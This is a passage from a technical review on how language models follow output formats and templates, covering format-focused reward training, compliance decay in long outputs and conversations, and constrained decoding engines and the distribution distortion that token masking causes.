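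### Training the model to keep a format

Developers who can train a model can also change the habit itself. Wang and colleagues tried this with FMBench, a set of 1,100 documents that a model must reorganise into a specified Markdown layout without changing the content. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 800 of the documents. They then applied reinforcement learning, drawing four outputs for each prompt and training the models to favour the better ones.

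The reward had two parts. The first measured how close the output was in meaning to a reference document. The second, meant to reward structure, measured the similarity between another model's summaries of the two documents. Neither part checked whether tables or code fences were valid. On the other 300 documents, similarity in meaning rose in all four models, for example from 0.9347 to 0.9507 for Qwen3-8B. Structure scores changed much less, rising from 0.9535 to 0.9603 for the smallest model and changing by less than 0.001 for the others. They started so high that there was little room for improvement, and a summary is unlikely to reveal a broken table. Wang and colleagues recommend rewards based on executable checks, and leave transfer to JSON and other formats for future work.

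Other projects already base training rewards on the result of a check. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes SchemaBench, a collection of about 40,000 JSON schemas whose creators trained a model using rewards from a detailed schema validator. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) applies this kind of training to diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On an older JSON benchmark with simple schemas, one such model matched the schema 88% to 96% of the time before the training and nearly always after it. On harder schemas from real software projects, training with the paper's refinements scored up to 14.1 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning.

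Rewarding a model only for passing a program's checks would be risky for the ethics dataset, since a nonsense question can match the pattern. *VerIF* (2025) combined code, which checked rules such as length, with a language model that judged rules about content and style. The trained model scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% without the code checks and 74.7% without the language model.

Training on some rules carries over to others, but unevenly. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a test with 58 new kinds of rule. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, which its researchers attributed to overfitting on IFEval. Training on more rules, and more varied ones, improved performance on unseen rules. In 2026, Ai2, the research institute that hosts IFBench, reported a top score of 82.9%, for Grok 4.20. It also noted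 that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training on coding or tool use, so developers have to train for it specifically.

VerIF trained a model on five types of rule and improved its scores on most of the types in IFEval, including some not covered in training. The exceptions were language, where the model already scored 100%, and "Startend", which requires a reply to end with an exact phrase or sit inside quotation marks. The Startend rules are among the closest in IFEval to a question template, because both fix exact text at a set position. A model that has been trained well to follow instructions in general may therefore still need training on the template itself, with a reward for both the question's pattern and its meaning.

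Developers can also address the habit at its source, in the preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reduced biases in reward models by adding pairs of answers in which the one with the unwanted feature is marked as worse. Developers could do the same for unrequested Markdown, but users of a finished model have to rely on the prompt or on checks outside the model.

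## Long outputs, extra tasks and stacked instructions

A model may also follow a template for the first few items of a list and then depart from it, or follow it on a simple request and break it when the same prompt includes an arithmetic problem. Part of the cause is that a longer output has more places to go wrong. The rest depends on how strongly the instruction influences the model compared with the other text in its context, including the model's own earlier output.

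### How slips add up in a batch

Suppose the ethics researcher adopts a longer template: "In your own opinion, is it morally acceptable for a person to [action] when [circumstance]?" Its 13 fixed words and two punctuation marks make 15 fixed tokens if each counts as one. If the model independently reproduces each token correctly with probability 0.995, it reproduces all the fixed text in a question with probability 0.995¹⁵, or 92.8%. If errors are also independent between questions, the probability that every question in a batch follows the template falls quickly as the batch grows.

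| Questions in a batch | Chance that all conform | Questions generated for each one accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.8% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 68.7% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 47.1% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 22.2% | 4.5 |
| 50 | 2.3% | 42.9 |

The last column assumes that one bad question makes the program reject the whole batch. A program that checks each question separately needs about 1.1 at any batch size.

In practice slips are not independent, because the model generates each question from text that includes the earlier ones. Ten questions that open with "In your own opinion" make that opening more likely in the eleventh, and a question that opens with "Do you think" likewise makes another such question more likely.

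In an invented example, a question conforms 99% of the time after a conforming question, but only 13% of the time after a deviating one. About 93% of all questions still conform, as before. But 57% of the batches of 50 are now entirely clean, and the other 43% contain about eight bad questions each. The researcher loses far fewer batches than the table predicts, but the bad batches contain long runs of the wrong wording.

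### The effect of earlier replies

In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's earlier replies affect later ones. They gave four models conversations of up to 50 turns under one instruction, such as using bullet points or starting every reply with a certain word. They filled the earlier turns with ready-made exchanges and rewrote the assistant's replies so that each either followed the instruction or broke it. All four models complied most often after replies that followed it and much less often after replies that broke it. The two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, still complied at high rates after replies that followed the instruction, even if the conversation never stated it.

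In a second experiment, they inserted a single reply that broke the style rules into an otherwise conforming conversation, five turns before the test. The table shows how often Gemma 2 27B then followed the rules.

| After the planted slip | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 84% | 9% | 2% |
| Bad reply replaced with a corrected one | 85% | 25% | 21% |
| Instruction repeated in the next turn | 86% | 90% | 88% |

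The first row doesn't establish that one slip derailed the conversation, because the experiment had no comparison without a slip. In the second row, correcting the bad reply did little for the longer conversations, while repeating the instruction restored compliance almost completely. For this model, distance from the instruction probably did more harm than the slip. A batch of 50 questions in one reply has a similar structure to a long conversation, with an instruction at the top and a growing series of the model's own items below it.

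### Adding a second task

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested whether models still follow a formatting rule when the prompt also contains an unrelated task. Mittal compares this to prospective memory, a person's ability to remember to do something later while busy with something else. The study started from 90 IFEval prompts, each pairing a small task, usually writing, with a rule such as using only capital letters. Mittal appended a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, GSM8K arithmetic problems or a news article to summarise. Across three models and over 8,000 prompts, the share of replies that followed the rule nearly always fell.

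| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Article to summarise | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

The abstract reports falls of 2% to 21%, while the full results range from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. Compliance didn't fall steadily as the number of problems grew, since DeepSeek and Llama complied more often when given three problems than when given one. The figures for five problems are also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 54% to 80% for o4-mini.

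Compliance fell most for rules about the end of a reply. Adding one arithmetic problem lowered DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 points and the other two models' by 17. Compliance with rules against using commas or certain words barely fell. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

Mittal also read all 187 replies that solved the added task correctly but broke a rule the model had kept without it. In about 90% of them, the model followed the rule in one part of the reply and broke it in another. One prompt asked for a rap song ending with "Peace!" and no words after it, followed by a news summary. o4-mini ended the song correctly and then wrote the summary, which broke the rule because "Peace!" no longer ended the reply. A person could reasonably have done the same, because the prompt never said that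 the rule covered both tasks. Some of the failures counted as forgetting were therefore probably caused by ambiguous prompts.

The ethics prompt contains only one task, so it avoids this problem. The problem would arise if the researcher also asked for a short justification after each question, because the model would then switch between templated and free text 20 times in every reply.

### Reminders and their limits

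As a remedy, Mittal proposes a prompt that puts the rule under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", then gives the task, and ends by telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions above. With this prompt, the three models complied 90% to 100% of the time, often more than they had with no added task.

However, these prompts also dropped the original writing task. For example, a comparison prompt asked for an article in capital letters and the answer to a trivia question, while the reminder prompt asked only for the answer, in capitals. The model therefore did not have to change tasks partway through, and it had less text in which to break the format. Replies with a trivia question averaged 248 tokens with the reminder prompts and 558 with the comparison prompts. The heading and the closing sentence also appeared together, so their separate effects are unknown.

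A separate experiment by Mittal is a cleaner test, because its paired prompts differed only in the closing reminder. The reminder raised average compliance by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, but in some conditions compliance was 20 points lower with it. A reminder that only refers back to earlier instructions may be too weak. Robinette and colleagues repeated the rule itself, so copying the template at the end of a long prompt probably works better than adding "follow the format above".

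Mittal also reports that o4-mini was less accurate on arithmetic when the prompt included a formatting rule. With one problem per prompt, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.9%. The paper also reports a fall from 93% to 27%, but the 93% comes from prompts with one problem and the 27% from prompts with three. The study didn't measure accuracy on three problems without a formatting rule, so the share of the larger fall caused by the rule is unknown.

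### Stacking several rules

The same experiment combined one, two, three or five compatible rules in a prompt. With one rule and no arithmetic, all three models complied every time. With five, o4-mini followed all the rules in 55% of replies, DeepSeek in 65% and Llama in 95%. Adding three arithmetic problems lowered the share to 32.5% for o4-mini and 75% for Llama, while DeepSeek stayed at 65%.

The rules probably interfere with one another, because these falls are larger than multiplying the individual compliance rates would predict. A model that keeps each rule about 99% of the time should keep five together about 95% of the time. Some rules clearly do interfere. Pairing a word limit with an exact number of bullet points lowered compliance in all three models by 15 to 22 points compared with ordinary pairs. Each figure comes from only about 20 prompts, so small differences mean little.

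The ethics prompt stacks several requirements: valid JSON, two named fields, 20 items, the template and the right category. Each request covers a single category, so the researcher can drop the category field from the prompt and have the program fill it in.

### Rules that last and rules that fade

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether models kept following eight formatting rules as conversations grew longer. In a simulated debugging session, the model read a file containing the rules at turn 2 and was asked for a detailed incident report between turns 5 and 25. Gamage ran each condition 30 times. Mistral Large 3 followed some of the rules more reliably than others.

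| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with a set marker | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No Markdown headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No use of "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

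Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. Three of the five prohibitions held up well, and in Qwen 3.5 only the ban on bullet points collapsed, with compliance falling from 60% to 10%. One of the requirements, the closing marker, was unreliable in Qwen 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron. Gemma 4 31B followed every rule throughout this version of the test. The study covers 12 models but recorded results for separate rules in only four.

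This seems to contradict Mittal, who found that prohibitions were the most robust rules. The difference may depend on what the model would write without the rule. Models tend strongly to use bullet points in a long incident report, so a model told not to use them has to resist that habit many times in every reply. The word "however" is easy to avoid, and so are most of the words that Mittal's prompts banned. Mittal's ban on commas is harder to explain this way, since commas are common, but the model had to follow it for only one reply.

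Position also matters. A prefix always goes at the very start of the reply, and every earlier reply that begins with "STATUS:" is another example to copy. A closing phrase has no fixed position, because the model has to place it where nothing else will follow. Both studies found closing rules fragile in at least some models.

Copying may also explain part of the decay, since a reply with bullet points becomes an example for the next one. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the rules being further back in the conversation. Extra text alone does seem to reduce compliance. When Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of unrelated tools, Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 fell from 73% to 50%.

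By this reasoning, the model should be least likely to get the opening of the ethics template wrong, because it comes at the start of each question and every earlier question in the batch repeats it. The model should be more likely to write the wrong number of questions, because it has to stop at the right place and no single earlier question shows where that is.

### Very long outputs

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer outputs by requesting documents of 5 to 500 sections, running each request five times to see how much the length varied. At up to 50 sections, models failed about half the time, and above 50 none completed the task. Asked for a story of 100 sections and about 20,000 words, GPT-4o mini wrote seven sections on average and DeepSeek-V3 about 21.

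The models failed mainly in two ways. Some stopped early, sometimes with a closing remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful". Others wrote the first few sections and then skipped to the last. In another test, 100 of the 500 sections had to meet specific requirements, such as containing a given keyword, and no model met them in more than 40 of those 100.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these limits are out of date, and a 50-question batch is far shorter than a 50-section story. Both failures could still occur in a long list of questions, and a program can detect them by counting the records or by numbering them and looking for gaps.

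He and colleagues also changed the generation software to block the end-of-reply token until the model had reached the last section, and to make the next section's heading more likely when one was due. Qwen2.5-7B's average length on the 100-section story rose from 445 words to 15,651. The original shortfall therefore came largely from the model stopping early, and less from an inability to write more.

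### Why the instruction weakens

Several groups explain these failures through attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier text. At each step, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In open-weight models, researchers can measure how much weight goes to the tokens that state a rule.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Fails* that scores on IFEval fell for 13 of 14 models when the models were asked to reason step by step before answering. Llama 3 8B had the largest drop, from 75.2% to 59.0%. Models trained to reason lost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.4 points lower with thinking on, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. Thinking models did better on Inverse IFEval, whose rules conflict with the habits models learn in training.

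Li and colleagues read the cases where reasoning changed the result. Reasoning often helped models produce structured output, such as valid JSON, and meet unusual requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It often made them worse at following simple mechanical rules, such as staying within a word limit or adding nothing after a required closing phrase. Asking the models to review and correct their answers reversed the loss in most of them but made some of the smallest ones worse.

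They also found that the average weight on the rule's tokens usually fell after reasoning, and fell further where reasoning had led the model to break a rule. This fits the idea that extra text dilutes the instruction. If dilution were the whole explanation, longer reasoning should do more harm, but Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between its length and compliance.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, appear to find the reverse. They took problems a model had already solved, turned features of its solutions, such as length or certain keywords, into rules, and asked it to solve the problems again under those rules. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 91.4% of them the second time. On mathematics problems, models put more weight on the rules in failed attempts than in successful ones.

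The two findings are compatible because they concern different failures. In Qi and colleagues' study, a failed attempt is a wrong answer rather than a broken format. In one of their tests, models obeyed the rules over 94% of the time but solved only 84% of the problems on average. Models might therefore break the format when they give a rule too little attention, and do the task less well when they give it too much.

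The measures also differ. Li and colleagues averaged the attention weight on each rule token, which tends to shrink as the text grows and more tokens share the total. Qi and colleagues divided their score by the rule's share of the whole text. That share also shrinks as the text grows, so their score tends to rise. The same attention pattern could therefore show a fall on one measure and a rise on the other.

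In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (October 2026), Xiang argues that attention weights are a misleading guide in any case, because trained models often put a lot of weight on the first token even though it carries nothing specific to the prompt. Xiang instead looked at the hidden state, the set of numbers that a model computes at each position. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by the same text, so any remaining difference in the hidden state had to come from the prompts.

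The difference shrank roughly as *t*^−α, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models beyond their first layers. With α at 0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. The prompt makes up a smaller share of the text as the output grows. If every token received equal weight, a prompt of 100 tokens would receive half of the attention after 100 tokens of output and 5% after 1,900. Xiang also proved an upper limit on how much of the difference can remain, but for trained models the limit is too loose to be informative at the lengths measured. All the models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for larger ones.

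On this account, the prompt affects later output mainly through the text the model has already produced. That would fit Robinette and colleagues' results, in which conforming replies could make up for a missing instruction. It would also suggest that models follow a template through a long batch more reliably than a rule that leaves no visible trace, such as "do not repeat a topic". These are inferences, though, and they don't easily explain why the closing marker in Gamage's tests was fragile, because it too would be visible in earlier replies.

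### One question per request or many

Asking for one question at a time removes most of these problems. The instruction is always close to the text it governs, and the model can't copy a bad question's wording into the next one. When a strict check finds an error, it discards one question instead of a whole batch.

Single requests also have drawbacks. A prompt of 150 tokens sent 1,200 times uses 180,000 input tokens, compared with 9,000 for 60 batches of 20. Each request also leaves out the questions written in the others, so the model may write about the same diary repeatedly. The choice between single and batched requests can also affect how well the content matches an intended mix. Single requests don't correct trained habits, such as writing "if" for "when".

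A compromise is to request five or ten questions at a time and include a few varied ones from earlier batches in the next prompt, with a request not to repeat them. These examples should all have passed the check, because a deviating example would encourage more deviations.

A trial can show which batch size to use. The researcher could generate 20 batches of 50 questions and calculate the pass rate at each position in the batch. If the rate falls towards the end, the batches are too long. If it is low from the first question, shorter batches won't help much, and the prompt or the template needs to change. If most failures are in a few batches, an early error has probably spread to later questions, and the program could stop a batch as soon as a question fails.

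## How constrained decoding works and what it guarantees

Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break the required format, whereas better prompts and smaller batches only make deviations less likely. At each step, a program called the engine computes the token mask, which lists the allowed and blocked tokens. Guidance, XGrammar, Outlines and llama.cpp are widely used open tools for constrained decoding, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer it through their APIs.

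### From a schema to a mask

An engine works from a grammar, a set of rules that defines which complete texts are valid. The developer can write the grammar directly or supply a schema for the engine to convert. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual steps for simple formats:

1. The engine turns the schema into a regular expression, a pattern that valid text must match.
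2. It turns the pattern into a finite-state machine. Each state marks a position in the pattern, and each character moves the machine from one state to another.
3. For every state, it finds the tokens that could still lead to valid text and stores them as a mask.

The engine does this once per schema. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) set out the loop that follows in *JSONSchemaBench*:

1. The engine updates its state to match the text so far and produces the mask.
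2. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
3. Software sets the blocked tokens to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Software draws a token. If it is the end-of-reply token, the reply is finished. Otherwise the software adds the token to the text and the loop repeats.

A finite-state machine can't handle formats that nest to any depth. Whether a closing brace is valid depends on which braces are still open, so the engine has to keep a list of them, called a stack. Chugh explains in a blog post that the number of possible stacks is unlimited, so the engine can't store a mask for each one in advance. OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, which can express this nesting, so a schema can describe, for example, a web page element that contains other elements of the same kind.

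Converting a schema into a grammar delays the first request that uses it. When OpenAI launched the feature in 2024, the delay was up to 10 seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one. Anthropic caches the grammar for 24 hours after its last use.

Constrained decoding can make generation slower or faster. In Geng and colleagues' tests on schemas for function calls, Llama 3.1 8B took 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints, about 30 with Outlines or llama.cpp, and 6.4 with Guidance. Guidance was faster because it inserts text without running the model wherever the grammar allows only one continuation, as with the fixed words of a question template.

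### The ethics template under a mask

Suppose the researcher asks for one ethics question at a time, as plain text, and gives the engine this pattern:

```
Is it acceptable to [^?\n]+ when [^?\n]+\?
```

Each pair of square brackets matches any character except a question mark or a line break, and the plus sign allows one or more of them. The mask changes as the question grows.

| Text so far | What the mask allows next |
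|---|---|
| Nothing | "Is", or a shorter piece such as "I" |
| Is it | " acceptable", or a shorter piece such as " accept" |
| Is it acceptable to read a diary | Any text without a question mark or line break |
| Is it acceptable to read a diary when its owner has died | The same, or a question mark |
| Is it acceptable to read a diary when its owner has died? | Only the end of the reply |

The mask prevents the model from beginning with "Here is" or "Would it be", but it blocks almost nothing in the slots. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures the model's freedom at each step as the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, this is 0 for fixed text and about 17 per token in a free slot.

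The mask matters most where the model would otherwise leave the template, as it tends to after "Is it acceptable to read a dead relative's diary". With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "?" | 60% | 0% |
| " when" | 20% | 50% |
| " if" | 10% | 25% |
| Other allowed tokens | 10% | 25% |

The mask cannot stop the model from writing "if", because the action slot accepts any words. If the model writes "read a diary if its owner has died", the engine treats all of that as the action and blocks the question mark until "when" appears. The model might then produce "Is it acceptable to read a diary if its owner has died when nobody else wants it?", which fits the pattern and passes every automatic check.

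Tightening the pattern can make the text worse. If the action could have at most six words, the model would reach the limit after "read a diary if its owner", and the mask would force "when" into the middle of the clause. Banning "if", "after" and similar words from the action slot would work better. A prompt that already makes "when" the likely choice would also work better, because the mask would rarely change the model's output.

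### Why tokens and grammar symbols do not line up

Grammars use symbols such as whole words, numbers and brackets, but models write in tokens, whose boundaries often don't match those of the symbols. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small programming language, in which the model has to write `(bvand s t)` and produces "b" and "v" as separate tokens. The parser, which tracks the structure of the whole expression, makes no progress until the operator's name is complete. But after "bv", the state of the lexer, which groups characters into symbols, already shows that only `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor` remain possible.

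A token can also cover parts of two symbols. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so " read" would include the last character of the template's fixed text and the start of the action. If the engine forced the fixed text through the space, the model would have to start the action with "read" without a space, which is an unusual sequence of tokens. Guidance avoids this with token healing, which removes the last token of the fixed text and lets the model replace it with one that crosses the boundary.

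Engines therefore have to check how every token in the vocabulary fits the grammar's symbols, which can be slow for complicated grammars. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) report that existing methods needed tens of minutes to prepare common grammars, and present a method that is about 18 times faster.

### What the guarantee leaves out

If the engine computes masks exactly, every completed output fits the grammar. The guarantee doesn't cover unfinished outputs, constraints the engine doesn't enforce, or the truth of the content. OpenAI advertises that developers don't need to validate or retry badly formatted replies, but its documentation lists cases where a reply might not match the schema.

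A token limit can still cut off a reply, even when the record is short, because the mask controls which tokens can come next and not how many there are. JSON allows any amount of blank space between its parts, so a mask that follows the JSON rules exactly may never block a line break. If the mask blocks the tokens the model would normally write, a line break may be the most likely one left, and each line break can make the next more likely. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, in a comment quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, wrote that a confused model sometimes "just prints technically valid output forever". The user then has to wait until the output reaches the limit and pay for the useless tokens. In October 2026 a thread about endless line breaks was still active on the OpenAI Developer Community forum. A grammar that permits no optional blank space would prevent this loop.

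Refusals also fall outside the guarantee. According to Anthropic's documentation, a refusal takes priority over the schema, but the user still pays for the tokens and the request still returns a success status code. A program therefore has to check the stop reason to detect a refusal. In the ethics dataset, refusals would probably be more common in some categories than in others.

Some constraints never become part of the mask. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, Claude's version does not support limits on numbers or string length. Anthropic's Python and TypeScript libraries move these limits from the schema to the field descriptions, so the model is asked to follow them but not forced to. The Python library then validates the reply, so the program can still catch violations. A developer who sends the schema without the library has to add that check.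 The missing length limit matters in practice because overlong text was the second most common fault in Verma's tests.

Masking can also make wrong content harder to spot. If the schema lists the four ethics categories and the model would have written "confidentiality", which isn't one of them, the mask shifts its probability to the permitted names. The record might then say "privacy", which is reasonable, or "honesty", which is wrong. The validator would have flagged "confidentiality", but it accepts both of these.

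### Coverage across engines

Engines differ in how much of the JSON Schema language they enforce. Geng and colleagues tested six engines on the JSONSchemaBench schemas, recording whether each engine accepted each schema without an error and whether the resulting output was valid. The open engines all ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The table gives the share of schemas that met each criterion, for two groups of schemas.

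| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | GitHub, 30–100 fields: accepted | GitHub, 30–100 fields: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 38% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 77% | 57% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 79% | 52% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 72% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 13% | 12% |

OpenAI rejected most of the harder schemas but nearly always produced valid output for those it accepted. Outlines did worse than using no engine on the GitHub schemas, mainly because it often exceeded the 40-second time limit. XGrammar accepted many schemas but enforced them only in part.

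A separate test by Geng and colleagues shows the same trade-off more directly. They used the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with examples of valid and invalid data. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 of the 43 test categories, but in 38 it was under-constrained, meaning that it let invalid data through. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 categories and was under-constrained in one. For a dataset, a compile error is usually safer than an under-constrained engine, because the developer knows that the constraint is missing.

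The engines in that study date from late 2024 and have changed since. OpenAI, for example, did not then support patterns or a minimum number of items, but now supports both. Picard, in *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, tested newer versions by comparing their masks step by step on 5,047 schemas. When the engines disagreed about a token, an engine that accepted it finished the output, and the test then validated the result. If one engine allowed a slash after "2026" in a date field and went on to produce "2026/05/26", the output would fail validation, showing that the engine should have blocked the slash.

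| Engine | Schemas it failed to compile | Tokens wrongly allowed | Tokens wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| llguidance (used by Guidance) | 424 | 429 | 1,470,773 |
| XGrammar | 38 | 3,417,108 | 90,877 |

Picard works for .txt, which makes dotjson. The company decided which disagreements were errors, and it excluded over three million for each engine as deliberate design choices. The counts also give a very rare token the same weight as a common one. The contrast between XGrammar and llguidance is more convincing than dotjson's perfect score, because it matches what Geng and colleagues found independently.

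To test an engine on the ethics template, the researcher can switch on the constraint and prompt for questions that begin "Would it be wrong to". If any reply begins that way, the engine isn't enforcing the pattern.

### How masking changes the distribution

A mask guarantees valid outputs, but it changes how often they occur relative to one another. Rejection sampling preserves the model's relative frequencies because it samples whole outputs without constraints and discards the invalid ones. Özgü and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step and a grammar that allows only 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings starting with 1.

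| String | Model alone | Masking | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| 10000 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| 01000, which is invalid | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

At the first step, both digits are allowed because each can lead to a valid string, so masking picks 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask blocks every 1, so the output has to be 00000. After a 1, the remaining four digits are unrestricted, so 10000 has a probability of 1/2 × 1/16, or 1/32. Rejection sampling keeps 17 of the 32 equally likely strings, so each of those 17 has a probability of 1/17.

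The mask fails to account for how likely the model is to finish a valid string after each choice. The correct probability of a next token is proportional to

```
P(token) × c(token)
```

where P is the model's own probability and c is the chance that the model, left to write freely after that token, would produce valid output. In the example, c is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. Masking in effect replaces c with 1 whenever it is above zero.

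The same grammar distorted a real model's output in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced it. The prompt asked Mixtral 8x7B for a binary string ending in 1. Without the grammar, the model produced one about 90% of the time. When masking enforced the grammar, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because so many came out as 00000.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example from programming in *AdapTrack*. A model has to complete a call to a function that calculates the rank of a matrix. Its most likely choice, at 57%, is `matrix_rank`, which the current version of the library no longer includes. The correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, is second at 19%. The mask allows "matrix" as the first token because the names of other functions start that way, and only then blocks "rank". With the mask, the model ends up with `matrix_power`, which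 does a different calculation, 58% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it.

The ethics template has the same weakness. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "read a diary" and "read a dead relative's diary" as the action, but then fits the template 80% of the time after the first and only 20% of the time after the second. Rejection sampling would produce the two actions in a ratio of four to one. Masking would produce them equally often and add a circumstance to many questions that didn't need one. Across a dataset, such effects could also change the mix of categories.

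The distortion is limited, however, because neither masking nor rejection sampling makes a valid output less likely than it was under the model alone. Masking divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their sum, which never lowers them. The two distributions therefore share the probability the model already gave to valid outputs and can differ only in the rest. If 84% of the model's unconstrained questions fit the template, the share of any kind of question can differ by at most 16 percentage points between masking and rejection sampling. In the five-digit example, the model produces a valid output 53% of the time, so the limit is 47 points, and the actual gap for 00000 is 44.

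Developers should describe the format in the prompt even when an engine enforces it, because the mask then has less to block. Anthropic automatically adds this description to the system prompt.

### Correcting the distortion while sampling

Park and colleagues coined the term grammar-aligned decoding for sampling valid outputs in proportion to their probabilities under the model. Rejection sampling does this exactly but becomes very slow when few outputs are valid. Calculating c exactly isn't feasible because it would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

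Their method, ASAp, estimates c from earlier samples. It starts with ordinary masking, which assumes that c is 1 for every allowed token. After each output, it lowers its estimates to account for the probability the mask blocked along the way. In the five-digit example, a single draw of 00000 corrects the estimate. The mask blocked half the probability at each of the last four steps, so the estimate of c after a 0 falls from 1 to 1/16, and the chance of starting the next string with 0 falls from 1/2 to the correct 1/17.

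ASAp takes longer to converge on real grammars. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs from Mistral 7B for each of 36 problems in program writing and sentence parsing. On one problem, ASAp gave the correct program 1,588 times, compared with 12 for masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it was correct 69 times, compared with 363 for masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp is slow because it has to come across each kind of error before it can correct for it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with output length. ASAp's estimates also apply only to the prompt that produced them, since a new prompt changes the model's probabilities. With only twenty or thirty requests per category, the ethics dataset probably wouldn't benefit much from ASAp.

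AdapTrack uses similar estimates but can go back and change tokens within a single output. In the matrix example, when the mask blocks "rank", the corrected probability of starting with "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise replaces it with another first token, most likely the start of `linalg`.

Li and colleagues tested this on 419 TensorFlow functions whose names are longer in the current version of the machine learning library than in an older one. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 Coder 7B produced the right current name when choosing the most probable token at each step, along with results on 1,000 files of real code from GitHub.

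| Method | TensorFlow functions | Real code |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 7.2% | 21.7% |
| Masking | 18.4% | 35.6% |
| AdapTrack | 54.9% | 49.3% |

Both tests use functions whose old names the model is likely to prefer, and masking does the most harm in such cases. On general programming problems the gains were much smaller. AdapTrack also had to run the model about 20% more often than masking when the old names were valid and 60% more often when they weren't. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the outputs that the method has explored while generating.

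### Learning the correction in advance

SHIM, which Özgü and colleagues published in August 2026, moves the work of estimating c to a training stage. For a given grammar, it labels 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the language model as valid or invalid, then trains a small model to predict, at each token, whether the output will turn out valid. The small model uses the candidate token, the parser's state and the lexer's state. The engine already tracks both states to compute its masks, so they require no extra computation. Training takes at most five minutes.

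During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the predicted chance that the token leads to a valid ending. Blocked tokens stay blocked, so the output still fits the grammar.

Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for short formulas about binary numbers. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far each method's distribution was from the one rejection sampling would give. For scale, masking in the five-digit example has a divergence of 0.47, using natural logarithms. The table shows their results averaged across the grammars.

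| Method | Average divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, logistic regression on the next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

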